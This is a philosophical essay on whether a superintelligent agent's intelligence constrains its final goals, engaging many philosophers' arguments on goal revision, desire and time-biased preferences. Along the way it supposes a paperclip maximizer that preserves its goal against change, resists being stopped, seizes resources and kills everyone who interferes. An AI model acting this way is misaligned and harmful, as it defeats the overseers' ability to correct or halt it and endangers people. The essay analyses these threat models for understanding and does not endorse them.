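An agent can preserve its goal only if that goal is definite. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligent agent with a complicated goal would have to work out what the goal was. Nobody can write a full definition of happiness in computer code, and even "paperclip" is hard to define. A definition would have to settle whether staples count, or clips far too small to hold paper, or clips in a simulated world. Most importantly, it would have to settle whether something counts as a paperclip if there is no paper left for it to hold and nobody left to use it. If such an object doesn't count, a paperclip maximizer would have a reason to leave some people and some paper alone.

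So the machine would have to learn its final goal, which raises a puzzle Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine adjusts its goal because the goal falls short of some standard, meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything.

Petersen thinks people escape the dilemma all the time. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, his new goals seem better, not just different. Even if he always wanted happiness and has only found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that deciding what it consists in is a large part of deciding what to want. Petersen proposes judging goals by the overall coherence among an agent's beliefs, its possible goals and its routes to achieving them. Coherence is demanding enough to guide reasoning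 but too formal to be a goal in its own right. If he is right, there is no sharp line between finding means to a vague end and working out what the end is, and an agent that excelled at one could hardly be hopeless at the other.

He then argues that this kind of reasoning could lead to ethical behaviour. Software can copy and alter itself, so an intelligent program would see no deep difference between its future self and a separate successor that carried on its projects. It would likewise see itself as carrying on its designers' projects, so it would try to make its goal cohere with theirs and settle on making useful paperclips. Since the designers' goals are not sharply separate from other people's, it might end up looking for a goal that fitted with everyone's.

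The first half of the argument is more convincing than the second. An agent unsure of its goal has no settled goal to protect, and has a good reason to think about what its goal is. But asking what one's goal is differs from asking whether it is worth having. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. The appeal to the designers is also doubtful, since many people use contraception even though they know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children.

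Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If engineers could define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and this were enough to get a superintelligent machine running, he thinks humanity would be in serious trouble.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, thinks the exception is unnecessary. He disputes what he calls the finality argument, which uses the reasoning behind goal preservation to claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal. He objects that what an agent wants depends on how it understands the world, even when its goal is stated in exact technical terms. A size in metres depends on the definition of a metre, which refers to light, a vacuum and seconds, and these in turn depend on a body of scientific theory. If the theory turns out to be wrong,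 the agent will have to reinterpret its goal. A chemist told to collect phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once thought to release, would have the same problem. She would have to decide whether to conclude that the task is impossible or to work out what the people who gave the order would have wanted if they had known better.

This shows that a goal can shift while its wording stays the same, but not that the goal would become more sensible. Totschnig himself stresses that nobody could predict where the shift would lead.

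His second objection, which he considers incontrovertible, is that an agent with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot", so it would adopt only goals it considered valid. He thinks people likewise sometimes change the direction of their lives because they have come to a new view about where value comes from.

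Totschnig's objection is less decisive than he suggests. An agent might know what people mean by a justification without needing one to act, just as a person can scratch an itch without thinking that scratching serves a value. And if the agent pursues a goal only because it serves some value the agent already holds, then promoting that value seems to be its real final goal, which it would have the usual reason to preserve. Totschnig could answer that the agent discovers values instead of starting with them, but he would then need to show that discovering a value would motivate the agent.

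Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig as a computer scientist. She agrees that it is hard to imagine a superintelligent agent so rigid about paperclips, but is not convinced that this proves such an agent is impossible. Her own objection to the finality argument is that it assumes perfect prediction. An agent that avoided every action it believed would change its goal could still change it by mistake. Real systems may also settle for an action that is good enough, or avoid risks even when that lowers expected utility, and such systems might occasionally change their goals on purpose.

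Agents therefore tend to preserve their goals, but they are not guaranteed to. Accidental changes, however, give little support to the hope that capable agents will criticize their goals. A paperclip maximizer that botched an upgrade might end up with the equally arbitrary goal of making staples.

### Abilities that may grow together

Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks that people who argue from what a clever agent could reflect on do not try to show this, though arguments about how minds develop come closer.

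Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, considers the hypothesis that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical features of a situation have a common root. Engineers tend to imagine building a general intelligence and adding ethics afterwards, in which case someone could also remove the ethics. If there is a common root, removing the ethics would seriously damage the rest of the intelligence.

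Railton bases part of his support on how infants learn, which is by forming expectations and correcting them. An infant most needs to predict the people around her. By nine months infants can discern people's goals from their behaviour, and they later learn that other people's desires and beliefs can differ from their own. They watch how people treat third parties and use this to decide whom to imitate or learn from. By three or four they will question a rule from an adult in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton suggests that the same general learning methods produce both their understanding of the world and their ethical sense.

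He also argues that psychopaths are not as coldly efficient as popular culture portrays them. The research he cites finds that they have serious deficits in attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harm, even to themselves, which makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans. People with "Machiavellian" personalities are a harder case for him, because they can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is easier than building one. He adds that no known human community consists mostly of such people, and that the communities that have done most to extend their abilities are the least Machiavellian.

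This evidence is suggestive, as he says, but it is about humans. Whatever makes a psychopath callous might also make him impulsive as a separate effect, and a machine could have one trait without the other. The example of the Machiavellians suggests that even a human can have one of the two abilities without the other. The point about communities may not apply to machines either, since many copies of one AI could share what they learned with each other and care nothing for anyone else.

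Predicting people is also different from caring about them. Railton thinks an artificial system could achieve a kind of empathy without feelings if it both became good at modelling people's inner states and gave their goals weight of their own. A system that wanted to manipulate people would need to model their inner states, but it would not need to give their goals that weight. Railton's hypothesis concerns what usually happens when a mind learns. As Dung notes, he does not claim that every possible superintelligent machine would be moral, so his hypothesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

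*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, from August 2026, goes further and calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". It argues that no agent can consider everything. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than any computer could examine, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An intelligent agent therefore needs a way to pick out the few worth considering, and animals use their values to do this. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before it has learned anything about poison. The paper argues that language models, which learn to predict human writing, absorb human values along with human knowledge and use both to pick out what is relevant. It concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

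An agent does need a way to ignore most of what it could think about, but chess programs manage this without any values beyond winning. They cannot examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, and they beat every human by estimating which positions are likely to lead to a win. One could reply on the paper's behalf that the real world is much messier than chess, so a maximizer would need a much richer sense of what is relevant, perhaps one learned from people. But the maximizer could still use that sense the way the contractor making paperclips for aliens uses his knowledge of steel.

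The argument may even count against the hope that capable agents would criticize their goals. If an agent's values determine which thoughts it considers, one with senseless values might rarely consider the thoughts that would show they are senseless. The paper also warns that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones. Those values would presumably shape the agents' thinking as much as anyone's values do.

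### The Moral Realism Tall Order

The circularity Häggström admits comes from his answer to the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't look beyond its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper measure, and then to pursue that. By this reasoning, no change of mind could count as an agent criticizing and giving up its final goal. The answer assumes that the goal is stable, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

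Häggström describes a set of claims that would make the assumption false, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. The claims are that there is an objectively true morality (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and that any such agent that knows it will be compelled to act on it. If all three are true, the paperclip maximizer will give up its goal, unless the true morality endorses making paperclips. If the third is false, it might learn the true morality and still pursue paperclips. Häggström has doubts about the Tall Order but thinks that people should give it some probability.

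Many philosophers accept the ideas behind this view. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of the philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate, and 45% favoured the opposite view. But many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can defeat the motivation. A paperclip maximizer could easily fall under these exceptions.

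Dung argues that even the strictest internalism offers little protection. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel any inclination to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say she is not making a genuine moral judgment when she calls something wrong. They could say the same about a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips.

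A supporter of the Tall Order could insist that a sufficiently intelligent agent would make *genuine* moral judgments, because otherwise it would have failed to learn something. But the professor seems able to do everything with moral vocabulary that other people can, except be moved by it. If the machine is like her, lacking moral insight need not make it a worse planner, and there would be no reason to expect that lack to stop it from becoming dangerous.

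Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one could think of an agent's final goal as moving, as the agent revises it, until it comes to rest. It could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of resting places, with an agent's starting point determining which one it reaches. Some criticizable goals would then be much less stable than others. A goal with an arbitrary exception for Tuesdays might not survive the search for coherence that Petersen describes, while a plain desire for paperclips, which is already coherent, might last indefinitely.

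## The view that nothing could be an agent with thoroughly senseless goals

Some philosophers hold that wanting anything requires meeting enough substantive conditions. Something that failed all of them would have no goals, and so would not be an agent. These views suggest that a machine could not have a senseless goal in the first place, whereas critics like Müller and Cannon suppose that it could start out with one and then reject it on reflection.

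### A saucer of mud

The best-known source for this idea is G. E. M. Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud. He doesn't plan to grow anything in it or study it, and he says he just wants it. In a passage that Lenman (2005) quotes in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, Anscombe writes that to use "want" this way, without saying anything more about it, "is to deprive the word of sense".

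In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling explains Anscombe's view that if we keep asking why someone wants something, we must reach an answer that presents the thing as desirable, and then there is no point in asking further. A woman might want a spade to dig her garden so that she can grow beans, which she finds delicious. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes Anscombe's condition that the agent may "falsely" believe that the thing has the good feature, but that the feature must "really be one of the many forms of good". Someone who wanted mud to cure his eczema would therefore make sense even if mud did nothing for eczema, because health is a real good. A machine that counts sand for the sake of having counted it seems to be like someone who wants mud but sees nothing good about having it.

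Lenman thinks much of the puzzle is about grammar. A man who says in a restaurant that he wants a fish means that he wants to eat one, and a man who says it on a river bank with a rod in his hand means that he wants to catch one. Listeners fill in the verb from what they know about people, but when a man says he wants a saucer of mud, they don't know which verb to choose. If he says he wants someone to bring him the mud and put it in his hands, everyone knows what he wants, which is why they think he is weird. It can be easy to tell what someone wants, such as the most uncomfortable seat on a plane, even when it is hard to see why they want it.

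This seems right, and it applies especially well to Bostrom's machines. "As many paperclips as possible" has borderline cases, such as staples, but it is clearer than most of what people say they want. A defender of Anscombe could still reply that a clear description of an outcome shows only what *would* satisfy a desire for it, not that anything in the machine deserves to be called a desire.

### The man who turns on radios

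Warren Quinn's paper "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) describes a man who is disposed to turn on radios. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and doesn't mind if the radio isn't tuned to a station. Smithies and Weiss add that he isn't disposed to feel attracted to turning radios on. As Lenman reports it, Quinn objects that an account of the man that mentions only this disposition leaves out evaluation. The man sees nothing good about a radio's being on, so the disposition does little to make sense of what he does, even though the outcome is perfectly clear.

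Many philosophers would say that the man in Quinn's example still wants to turn on radios. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is that dispositions to act are the only essential feature of desire. On this view, if Nora is disposed to get herself some tea, she wants tea, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are a side effect. Pineda-Oliva defends a theory of this kind against Quinn's example in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*.

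Smithies and Weiss take a view closer to Quinn's. They think desires give people reasons to act only insofar as those desires are dispositions to have certain feelings, such as attraction. But this would be an odd objection to a paperclip maximizer in particular, because if a machine had no feelings, its desires would give it no reasons of this kind even if it spent all its time developing a malaria vaccine.

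Quinn's man is also probably not much like a paperclip maximizer. As described, he might have little more than a tic. If he also took a job at a radio factory, campaigned against power cuts and learned to repair broken sets, it would be much harder to deny that he wanted radios to be on. Bostrom similarly concedes that an agent may not really "have" a set of motivations unless they work as part of its decision-making. A pointless goal could meet this condition as well as a sensible one, because the condition concerns how a goal is connected to planning.

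Lenman offers a partial compromise. He thinks evaluation arises from having many desires in stable patterns. Someone might turn on the radio because music will give him pleasure, because he would regret a life without pleasure, and because people tend not to like those who are joyless. These further desires make his action intelligible in a way that a single desire would not. A creature that only ever wanted to keep eating plankton would probably never form the concept of a reason. Quinn could therefore be right that its mind lacks something important, but the creature would still eat plankton.

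### What makes a desire a desire for one thing and not another

David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, asks a more basic question about what makes a mental state a desire for one thing rather than another. Part of his answer is that an interpretation of someone's mental states has to fit what the person does. For instance, a state interpreted as an intention to raise a hand should usually cause the hand to go up.

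Lewis argues that an interpretation of a person must do more than fit her behavior. In his simplified model, an interpretation consists of two functions: C, which gives the probabilities she assigns to possible worlds (complete ways things could be) before she gets any evidence, and V, which scores how desirable she finds each world. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence E she receives, she does something whose expected score, calculated with the updated probabilities C(–|E), is at least as high as that of any alternative.

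Consider two worlds in which she has the same experiences and does the same things. They differ only in that a distant planet, which she will never hear about, is peaceful in one and full of misery in the other. Suppose she thinks the two worlds equally likely, and a sensible interpretation gives the peaceful one a score of 10 and the miserable one a score of 0. The average is 5. Swapping the scores leaves the average at 5, and only the average affects what she does. An interpretation on which she hopes for hidden misery therefore fits her behaviour just as well as the sensible one.

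To rule out such interpretations, Lewis appeals to principles of charity, which favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life. An interpreter should presume that the subject has a basic desire for a long life, rather than a desire for a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. Lewis thinks that scoring highly on such principles is part of what it *is* for a mental state to be about something, so a correct interpretation must respect them. He does not offer this as a finding about human psychology.

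Lewis says that evidence can defeat the presumptions, so they do not necessarily rule out a mind whose basic desires are all senseless. He discusses "quaddition", which is like addition except that the answer is 5 whenever one of the numbers is above a certain limit. People who do sums intend to add, and nothing special has to be true of them for this interpretation to be right. But someone could intend to "quadd", perhaps to tease philosophers, if she said or thought something that made the ordinary interpretation fit badly.

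A paperclip maximizer would provide plenty of evidence of this sort. If it melted down hospitals for wire, an interpreter who insisted that it really cared about health would have to say that it believed paperclips cured people, and then explain why it kept going after every clinical trial had failed. And if the standard is what is reasonable given the subject's history, making paperclips could count as a reasonable goal for a machine that has only ever been trained to make them.

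Lewis is mostly concerned with desires that draw arbitrary distinctions, like the one about Mondays. A plain desire for more paperclips doesn't have this fault, though the principle of charity may give us other reasons to attribute sensible desires.

His theory gives even less support to the hope that senseless goals would make a machine safer. In his model, two interpretations that fit equally well make the same predictions about what the subject will do after any given evidence. If charity is needed to choose between them, the choice can improve an interpreter's opinion of the machine, but it doesn't change what the machine does.

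### Whether there can be rational means without reasons for ends

Bostrom's reply relies on the idea that an agent could be perfectly rational about means whatever its ends. Korsgaard (2008) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, that this idea is confused. Most philosophers assume that people ought to take the means to their ends, and argue only about whether reason requires anything more. Korsgaard concludes that nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also ends they are required to have.

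In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) argues that a desire for health might cause someone to want to exercise, but it doesn't follow that she *ought* to exercise. That requirement applies only when she wills to be healthy, which means committing herself to bringing it about. If she has no reason to will the end, she has no reason to take the means either. Korsgaard thinks that both the requirement to take the means and Kant's moral law are part of what it is to act.

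If Korsgaard is right, a machine with only senseless ends could not have the "impeccable instrumental rationality" that Bostrom allows Parfit's man. It isn't so clear that the machine would fail to be an agent, because she also says that not every attempt at willing meets the standards for willing. Perhaps a paperclip maximizer would be an agent, but a very bad one, regardless of how many paperclips it made.

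Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, replies that people can commit themselves to ends they don't endorse. On the first warm day of term, a lecturer might go to the beach without really accepting that the sea and sand are any reason to miss his class. People also readily put off work they consider worthwhile. Wallace uses "cleverness" for effectiveness in pursuing ends one believes to be bad, and he regards it as a form of instrumental rationality.

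Korsgaard could answer that the lecturer has many other ends that he does endorse. His cleverness might depend on his being mostly reasonable, and if so, he is a poor model for a machine with only senseless ends. Still, her argument is about which requirements apply to an agent, and it does not show that an agent would be unable to do things it isn't required to do. For example, few people would say that a chess program has a duty to protect its queen, but it does so reliably.

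### The argument against the orthogonality thesis

None of these four philosophers was writing about AI. Anscombe was trying to understand intentional action, Lewis was defending a theory of properties, and Quinn and Korsgaard were arguing about the basis of morality and practical reason. But one could combine their ideas into an argument against Bostrom's thesis:

1. Something has final goals only if enough of what it seems to pursue makes sense as worth pursuing.
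2. Nothing that a pure paperclip maximizer seems to pursue for its own sake makes sense in this way.
3. So a pure paperclip maximizer would have no final goals and would not be an agent.
4. The orthogonality thesis implies that there could be a highly intelligent agent whose final goal was to make paperclips.
5. So the orthogonality thesis is false, or at least much less general than it appears.

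The first premise is the weakest. It conflicts with the most popular theory of desire, and Lewis supports it only as a presumption that evidence can overturn.

If no agent could have a thoroughly senseless goal, such as making paperclips, that would be true of stupid machines as well as intelligent ones. Intelligence and final goals could therefore still vary independently, but there would be fewer possible final goals than Bostrom supposed. There is no reason to think the remaining goals would all be harmless. People easily see power and glory as good in some respect, and they have started many wars over them.

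### A world full of paperclips

Suppose the argument succeeds anyway. A machine buys up iron mines, designs better factories, disables everyone who tries to interfere, and turns most of the world into paperclips. Philosophers who accept the argument should say that the machine never wanted any paperclips, because it never wanted anything. It would still have made just as many paperclips and left nobody alive.

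Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent system, or "optimization process", could be "so alien" that nothing in it clearly plays the roles that beliefs and desires play in humans. He still describes such a system as motivated to pursue a final goal, and Anscombe would presumably object to that description.

Dung offers a less demanding notion of a goal that avoids the objection. To say that a system has a goal, in this sense, is to describe a pattern in its behaviour. A machine has the goal of making paperclips if it reliably does what will lead to more of them in a wide range of circumstances, whether or not it sees anything good in paperclips.

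Dung replies to the strictest moral internalists in the same way. These internalists can deny that a murderous machine's verdicts about killing are genuine moral judgments, but this only affects how people should describe the machine. As Dung says, "This is not comforting", and learning that the machine had no genuine goals would be no more comforting.

A critic might object that this reply still relies on the idea of goals after giving it up. People expect a paperclip maximizer to seize resources because they think it wants paperclips and will see that resources are useful. If it doesn't want anything, perhaps they have no basis for the prediction. But the prediction requires only that the machine's choices follow a pattern. If a machine consistently picks whichever plan would lead to the most paperclips, one can expect it to secure its electricity supply, whether or not making paperclips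 counts as a goal.

To avoid this conclusion, the critic would have to claim that nothing could plan so well without seeing something good in what it was planning for. That is a claim about how minds work, so an analysis of the word "want" cannot establish it. It would need the sort of evidence that Railton draws from child development.

A machine without genuine goals might be slightly harder to stop. If a machine believed that paperclips were valuable, someone could try to convince it that they weren't. A machine more like Quinn's radio man would have no such belief to challenge. People could still bargain with it, though, since it would tend to accept any deal that led to more paperclips.

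### Goals that are only partly senseless

The argument gives some reason to be careful about ascribing a wholly senseless goal to anything. Anscombe and Lewis are right that output alone doesn't show what goals, if any, a system has. A machine on a production line makes thousands of paperclips a day without wanting any of them. A more sophisticated system that did the same might be carrying out what it took to be its owner's wishes. To find out, one would have to see what it did when the owner asked it to stop.

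But many goals that are open to criticism still make some sense. A machine that tried to maximize a company's profits, or to keep one patient alive no matter how much this harmed everyone else, would be pursuing something with an obvious point, and people would criticize its goal for what it left out. Even on the strictest of these views, the machine would count as having a goal, and it could be extremely dangerous.

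Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, is another example. Any interpreter could easily see why he wants to avoid pain on the other six days. Lewis tells interpreters not to assume arbitrary exceptions like this one without evidence, but the man provides the evidence by booking painful operations on Tuesdays.

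## The view that some criticizable goals make an agent a worse planner

Parfit's man will not want his painful Tuesday operation when Tuesday comes. If he then pays to cancel it, he will have spent money undoing his own plan. A strange goal might therefore limit an agent by leading it to work against itself. Philosophers and economists have long studied this kind of behavior, mostly to find out which preferences are irrational. Their examples also help to show which preferences make an agent less effective, though these are not always the same preferences.

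### Going round in circles

The standard example is a money pump, a series of trades that takes someone's money and gives nothing in return. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, describes an ice-cream lover, Jones, who prefers chocolate to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla, and vanilla to chocolate. She starts with a pint of vanilla. A trader offers her strawberry for the vanilla plus a small payment, and lets her choose how small. He then offers chocolate for the strawberry, and finally vanilla for the chocolate. She accepts every offer and ends up with the vanilla she started with and less money. She could see from the start that the trades would end this way, but each one got her something she preferred to what she had.

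Jones might avoid the loss by refusing the first trade, since nobody can swap strawberry for chocolate without having any strawberry. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) presents an improved version, which he credits to Dougherty, that rules this out. The customer starts with an apple pie, a blueberry pie and a cherry pie, so she can make any of the three trades whether or not she makes the others. Each trade costs her ten cents, and after all three she has the same pies and thirty cents less.

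Jones's preferences make her a worse planner, but they are also inconsistent, whatever one thinks of ice cream. Humeans can therefore criticize her as readily as Parfit does, and her case does not show that failing a substantive condition puts an agent at any disadvantage. A better test would be an agent whose preferences are consistent at any one moment but seem objectionable for some other reason. People who care about *when* things happen to them are good candidates.

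### The patient who takes both pills

Most people would rather have a painful experience behind them than ahead of them. Someone who wakes up in hospital with amnesia, unsure whether she had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a two-hour one tomorrow, will probably hope that she had the four-hour one. Dougherty shows that this preference can lead people who also dislike risk to choose more pain, even though the hope seems reasonable, and also harmless because nobody can move an operation from the future into the past.

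In his example, a patient enters hospital on a Monday and is equally likely to have either of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday. The late course involves only three hours, on Thursday. Any operation will leave her with amnesia for several days, so on Wednesday she still won't know which course she is on, although she will know what day it is.

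On Monday the patient therefore faces either five hours of pain or three. Because she dislikes risk, she would accept a little more pain on average to narrow the gap between the two outcomes. She can take a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. The pill cuts the gap from two hours to one and adds one minute to her expected pain. Dougherty stipulates that she finds this worthwhile, so she takes it. If she would accept only a few extra seconds, one could adjust the pill.

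By Wednesday she sees things differently. If she had an operation on Tuesday, it is over and she no longer minds it. The bad news would now be that she is on the late course, with most of her pain still to come. Another pill would lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shorten it by 30 minutes on the late one. It narrows the gap in her *future* pain without changing the average, so she takes that too. Her total pain, in minutes, depends on her choices as follows:

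| Pills taken | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 | 180 |
| Monday's only | 271 | 211 |
| Wednesday's only | 330 | 150 |
| Both | 301 | 181 |

Whichever course she is on, taking both pills gives her one more minute of pain than taking neither, and she gains nothing for it.

She can know all this in advance and still take both pills. On each of the two days, she wants that day's pill whatever she does on the other day. She would always rather take neither than both, but she can't choose between those two options unless she can bind herself in advance. Dougherty compares her situation to a prisoner's dilemma between the patient on Monday and the patient on Wednesday. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

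Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, objects to the kind of risk aversion that the example needs. Economists usually explain dislike of risk by saying that each extra unit of a good matters less than the one before. Twenty dollars may be worth less than twice as much to someone as ten, so it makes sense to prefer a certain ten dollars to an even chance of twenty or nothing. But two hours of pain seem to be twice as bad as one if the patient finds both hours equally painful. The patient's mistake may therefore be her attitude to risk. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, answers a similar argument that Greene later made with Meghan Sullivan. He points out that people might dislike risk itself, without thinking that the second hour of pain is worse than the first.

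Podgorski also adapts a case of Christian Tarsney's that involves time travel but doesn't require any aversion to risk. A demon who is giving Tim thousands of electric shocks offers to make the next three painless if Tim will take two extra ones several days later. Tim agrees. Later the demon tells him that unless he takes one more shock now, a message will go back in time and add five to the shocks he has already had. Tim doesn't mind shocks that are over, so he refuses. If he had turned down the original offer and taken the one later shock, he would have had two fewer early shocks and one fewer late one.

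These disputes affect which of the patient's attitudes is to blame, but she suffers the extra minute of pain either way. The example is a problem for anyone who hopes that criticizable goals make agents plan badly. Nearly everyone prefers past pain to future pain, and many philosophers think this preference is obviously reasonable. The preference also would not have caused the extra pain by itself, so whether a preference makes someone a worse planner can depend on what else they want. If the patient had not minded risk, she would have refused Monday's pill, and if she had cared equally about past and future pain, she would have refused Wednesday's.

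### Two men who ignore Tuesdays

Parfit's man, unlike the patient, has a preference that almost everyone finds bizarre. Sharon Street distinguishes a man who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain only beforehand from one who stays indifferent while he is feeling it, and how much the preference harms Parfit's man depends on which of the two he is. The first man will try on Tuesday to undo what he had arranged. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over his body each Tuesday. One could call the first man the wavering man and the second, who never changes his mind, the steady man.

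An invented example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose that on Monday both men expect 60 minutes of pain on Wednesday. A clinic offers to replace this with 600 minutes of equally bad pain on Tuesday. Both accept, because on Monday neither gives any weight to pain on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, before the pain begins, the clinic offers to replace the 600 minutes with 65 minutes on Wednesday.

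The wavering man now cares about Tuesday's pain, so he accepts. He ends up with 65 minutes of pain on Wednesday, when he could have had 60 by refusing both offers. He counts Wednesday's pain in full on both Monday and Tuesday, so this outcome is worse by his standards on either day. His preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning they reverse as time passes even though he has learned nothing new. This makes him exploitable, at least if he doesn't foresee the reversal or bind himself in advance.

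The steady man refuses the clinic's new offer because it would replace 600 minutes of pain on Tuesday, which don't matter to him, with 65 minutes that do. He goes through the pain on Tuesday and, by his own standard, still has a perfect week.

Judged by his own goals, the steady man is the better planner. The wavering man does worse because on Tuesdays he cares about pain like everyone else. Most people would still much rather be the wavering man, because his change of heart spares him almost nine hours of pain.

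Street suggests that a man who is always indifferent to his pain on Tuesdays, even when Tuesday comes, may not be so irrational. He might be like a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. Chappell replies that such a man might not be suffering on Tuesdays, in which case he isn't ignoring suffering because of the date. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain.

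Chappell thinks the purest version of the case is a man whose psychology is the same every day and who cares about the date as such. He would choose intense suffering on a Tuesday over moderate suffering on a Wednesday, even if a machine made Tuesday's experience feel exactly as it would on other days, perhaps by convincing him that it was Wednesday. Chappell finds him just as irrational. But he has no more trouble planning than Street's version, because he ranks any two futures the same way whatever day it is. If the machine convinced him that it was Wednesday, he might well pay to escape, but because of a false belief rather than his indifference.

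Bostrom's claim that Parfit's man could have impeccable instrumental rationality therefore seems right about the steady man, but it needs qualifying for the wavering man, who is the one Parfit described. He might plan perfectly each day for what he wants that day, but over the whole week his plans work against each other and compete for the same resources.

### Lines that move with the agent

An arbitrary distinction in someone's preferences doesn't have to cause this sort of conflict. Podgorski imagines a man called Garfield who especially dislikes being in pain on Mondays, whether those Mondays are past, present or future. Garfield would choose an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday over the same operation with anaesthetic next Monday. He is even relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. No trader could exploit Garfield as the clinic exploits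 the wavering man, because how much Garfield minds pain on a given day doesn't depend on what day it is now.

A goal can make an agent a worse planner when it depends on a cutoff measured from the present, because the cutoff moves as time passes. Parfit imagines a man who cares less about anything more than a year away. He chooses three weeks of pain just over a year from now rather than two weeks of pain just under a year from now. Two months later, both pains are less than a year away, and he prefers the two weeks. Someone could charge him a fee to switch to the longer pain and later charge him another to switch back.

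Something similar could happen to Parfit's Within-a-Mile-Altruist. Suppose he lives in Westby and pays to have a flood barrier moved there from Eastby. If he then moves to Eastby and pays to have the barrier brought back, he has paid twice and the barrier is back where it started. A man who cared only about the people of Westby, wherever he lived, would be drawing just as arbitrary a line, but he would pay only once.

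A line or scale that moves with the agent doesn't always produce a reversal either, as the ways people discount the future show. Greene describes someone who would rather have a $100 cheque now than a $200 cheque in three years, but would rather have $200 in nine years than $100 in six. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. One formula for it divides a reward's value by 1 + D*i*, where *i* is the number of years until it arrives and D measures impatience. If D is 0.5, the $200 nine years away counts for about $36 and the $100 six years away for $25, so the person prefers to wait. Six years later, the $100 is available at once and counts for $100, while the $200 is three years away and counts for $80, so the person now prefers the $100.

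Exponential discounting instead divides the value by (1 + D)*ⁱ*, so each year of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. The $200 always arrives three years after the $100, so the person keeps preferring whichever cheque they preferred at the start. If they are impatient enough, they may still ruin their old age for small treats now. Philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls thought it unreasonable to care less about a good just because it comes later, and this objection applies to both kinds of discounting. But as long as people keep discounting in the same way, only the hyperbolic kind makes them pay to reverse their own decisions.

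The same distinction would matter for machines. A machine that never cared about paperclips made on Tuesdays could do its repairs then and lose nothing it valued. A machine that ignored only *future* Tuesdays might rent out its factory for Tuesday at a very low price, then pay a lot on Tuesday morning to get it back. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would not have this problem, however pointless its goal was.

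Parfit's examples may also make strange goals seem more of a handicap than they usually are, because so many of them are about pain. People in agony generally want it to stop, whatever they wanted before, and that strong desire conflicts with a strange attitude to their own pain. Counting sand, by contrast, need not create any desire to stop, at least in a machine that cannot get bored.

In these cases, conflicts between an agent's preferences, rather than their oddness, make it a worse planner. Signs that a machine undoes its own work would therefore be better evidence that it is weakened than the strangeness of its goal.

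### Sensible people who defeat themselves

If conflict between goals is what makes an agent a worse planner, it should also make planners worse when their goals are perfectly good. Hedden discusses a version of one of Parfit's cases, in which a Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist at twenty and knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He will inherit $100,000 when he is sixty. At twenty he can sign a binding contract to give half of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give the other half to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to commit his half, whatever he does at the other age. The two gifts cancel out, so he gives away his whole inheritance to no effect. At both ages he would have preferred keeping all the money to this outcome.

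Two decent goals, such as two political causes, can be as bad for a person's plans as one bizarre goal if he holds them at different times and each leads him to work against the other.

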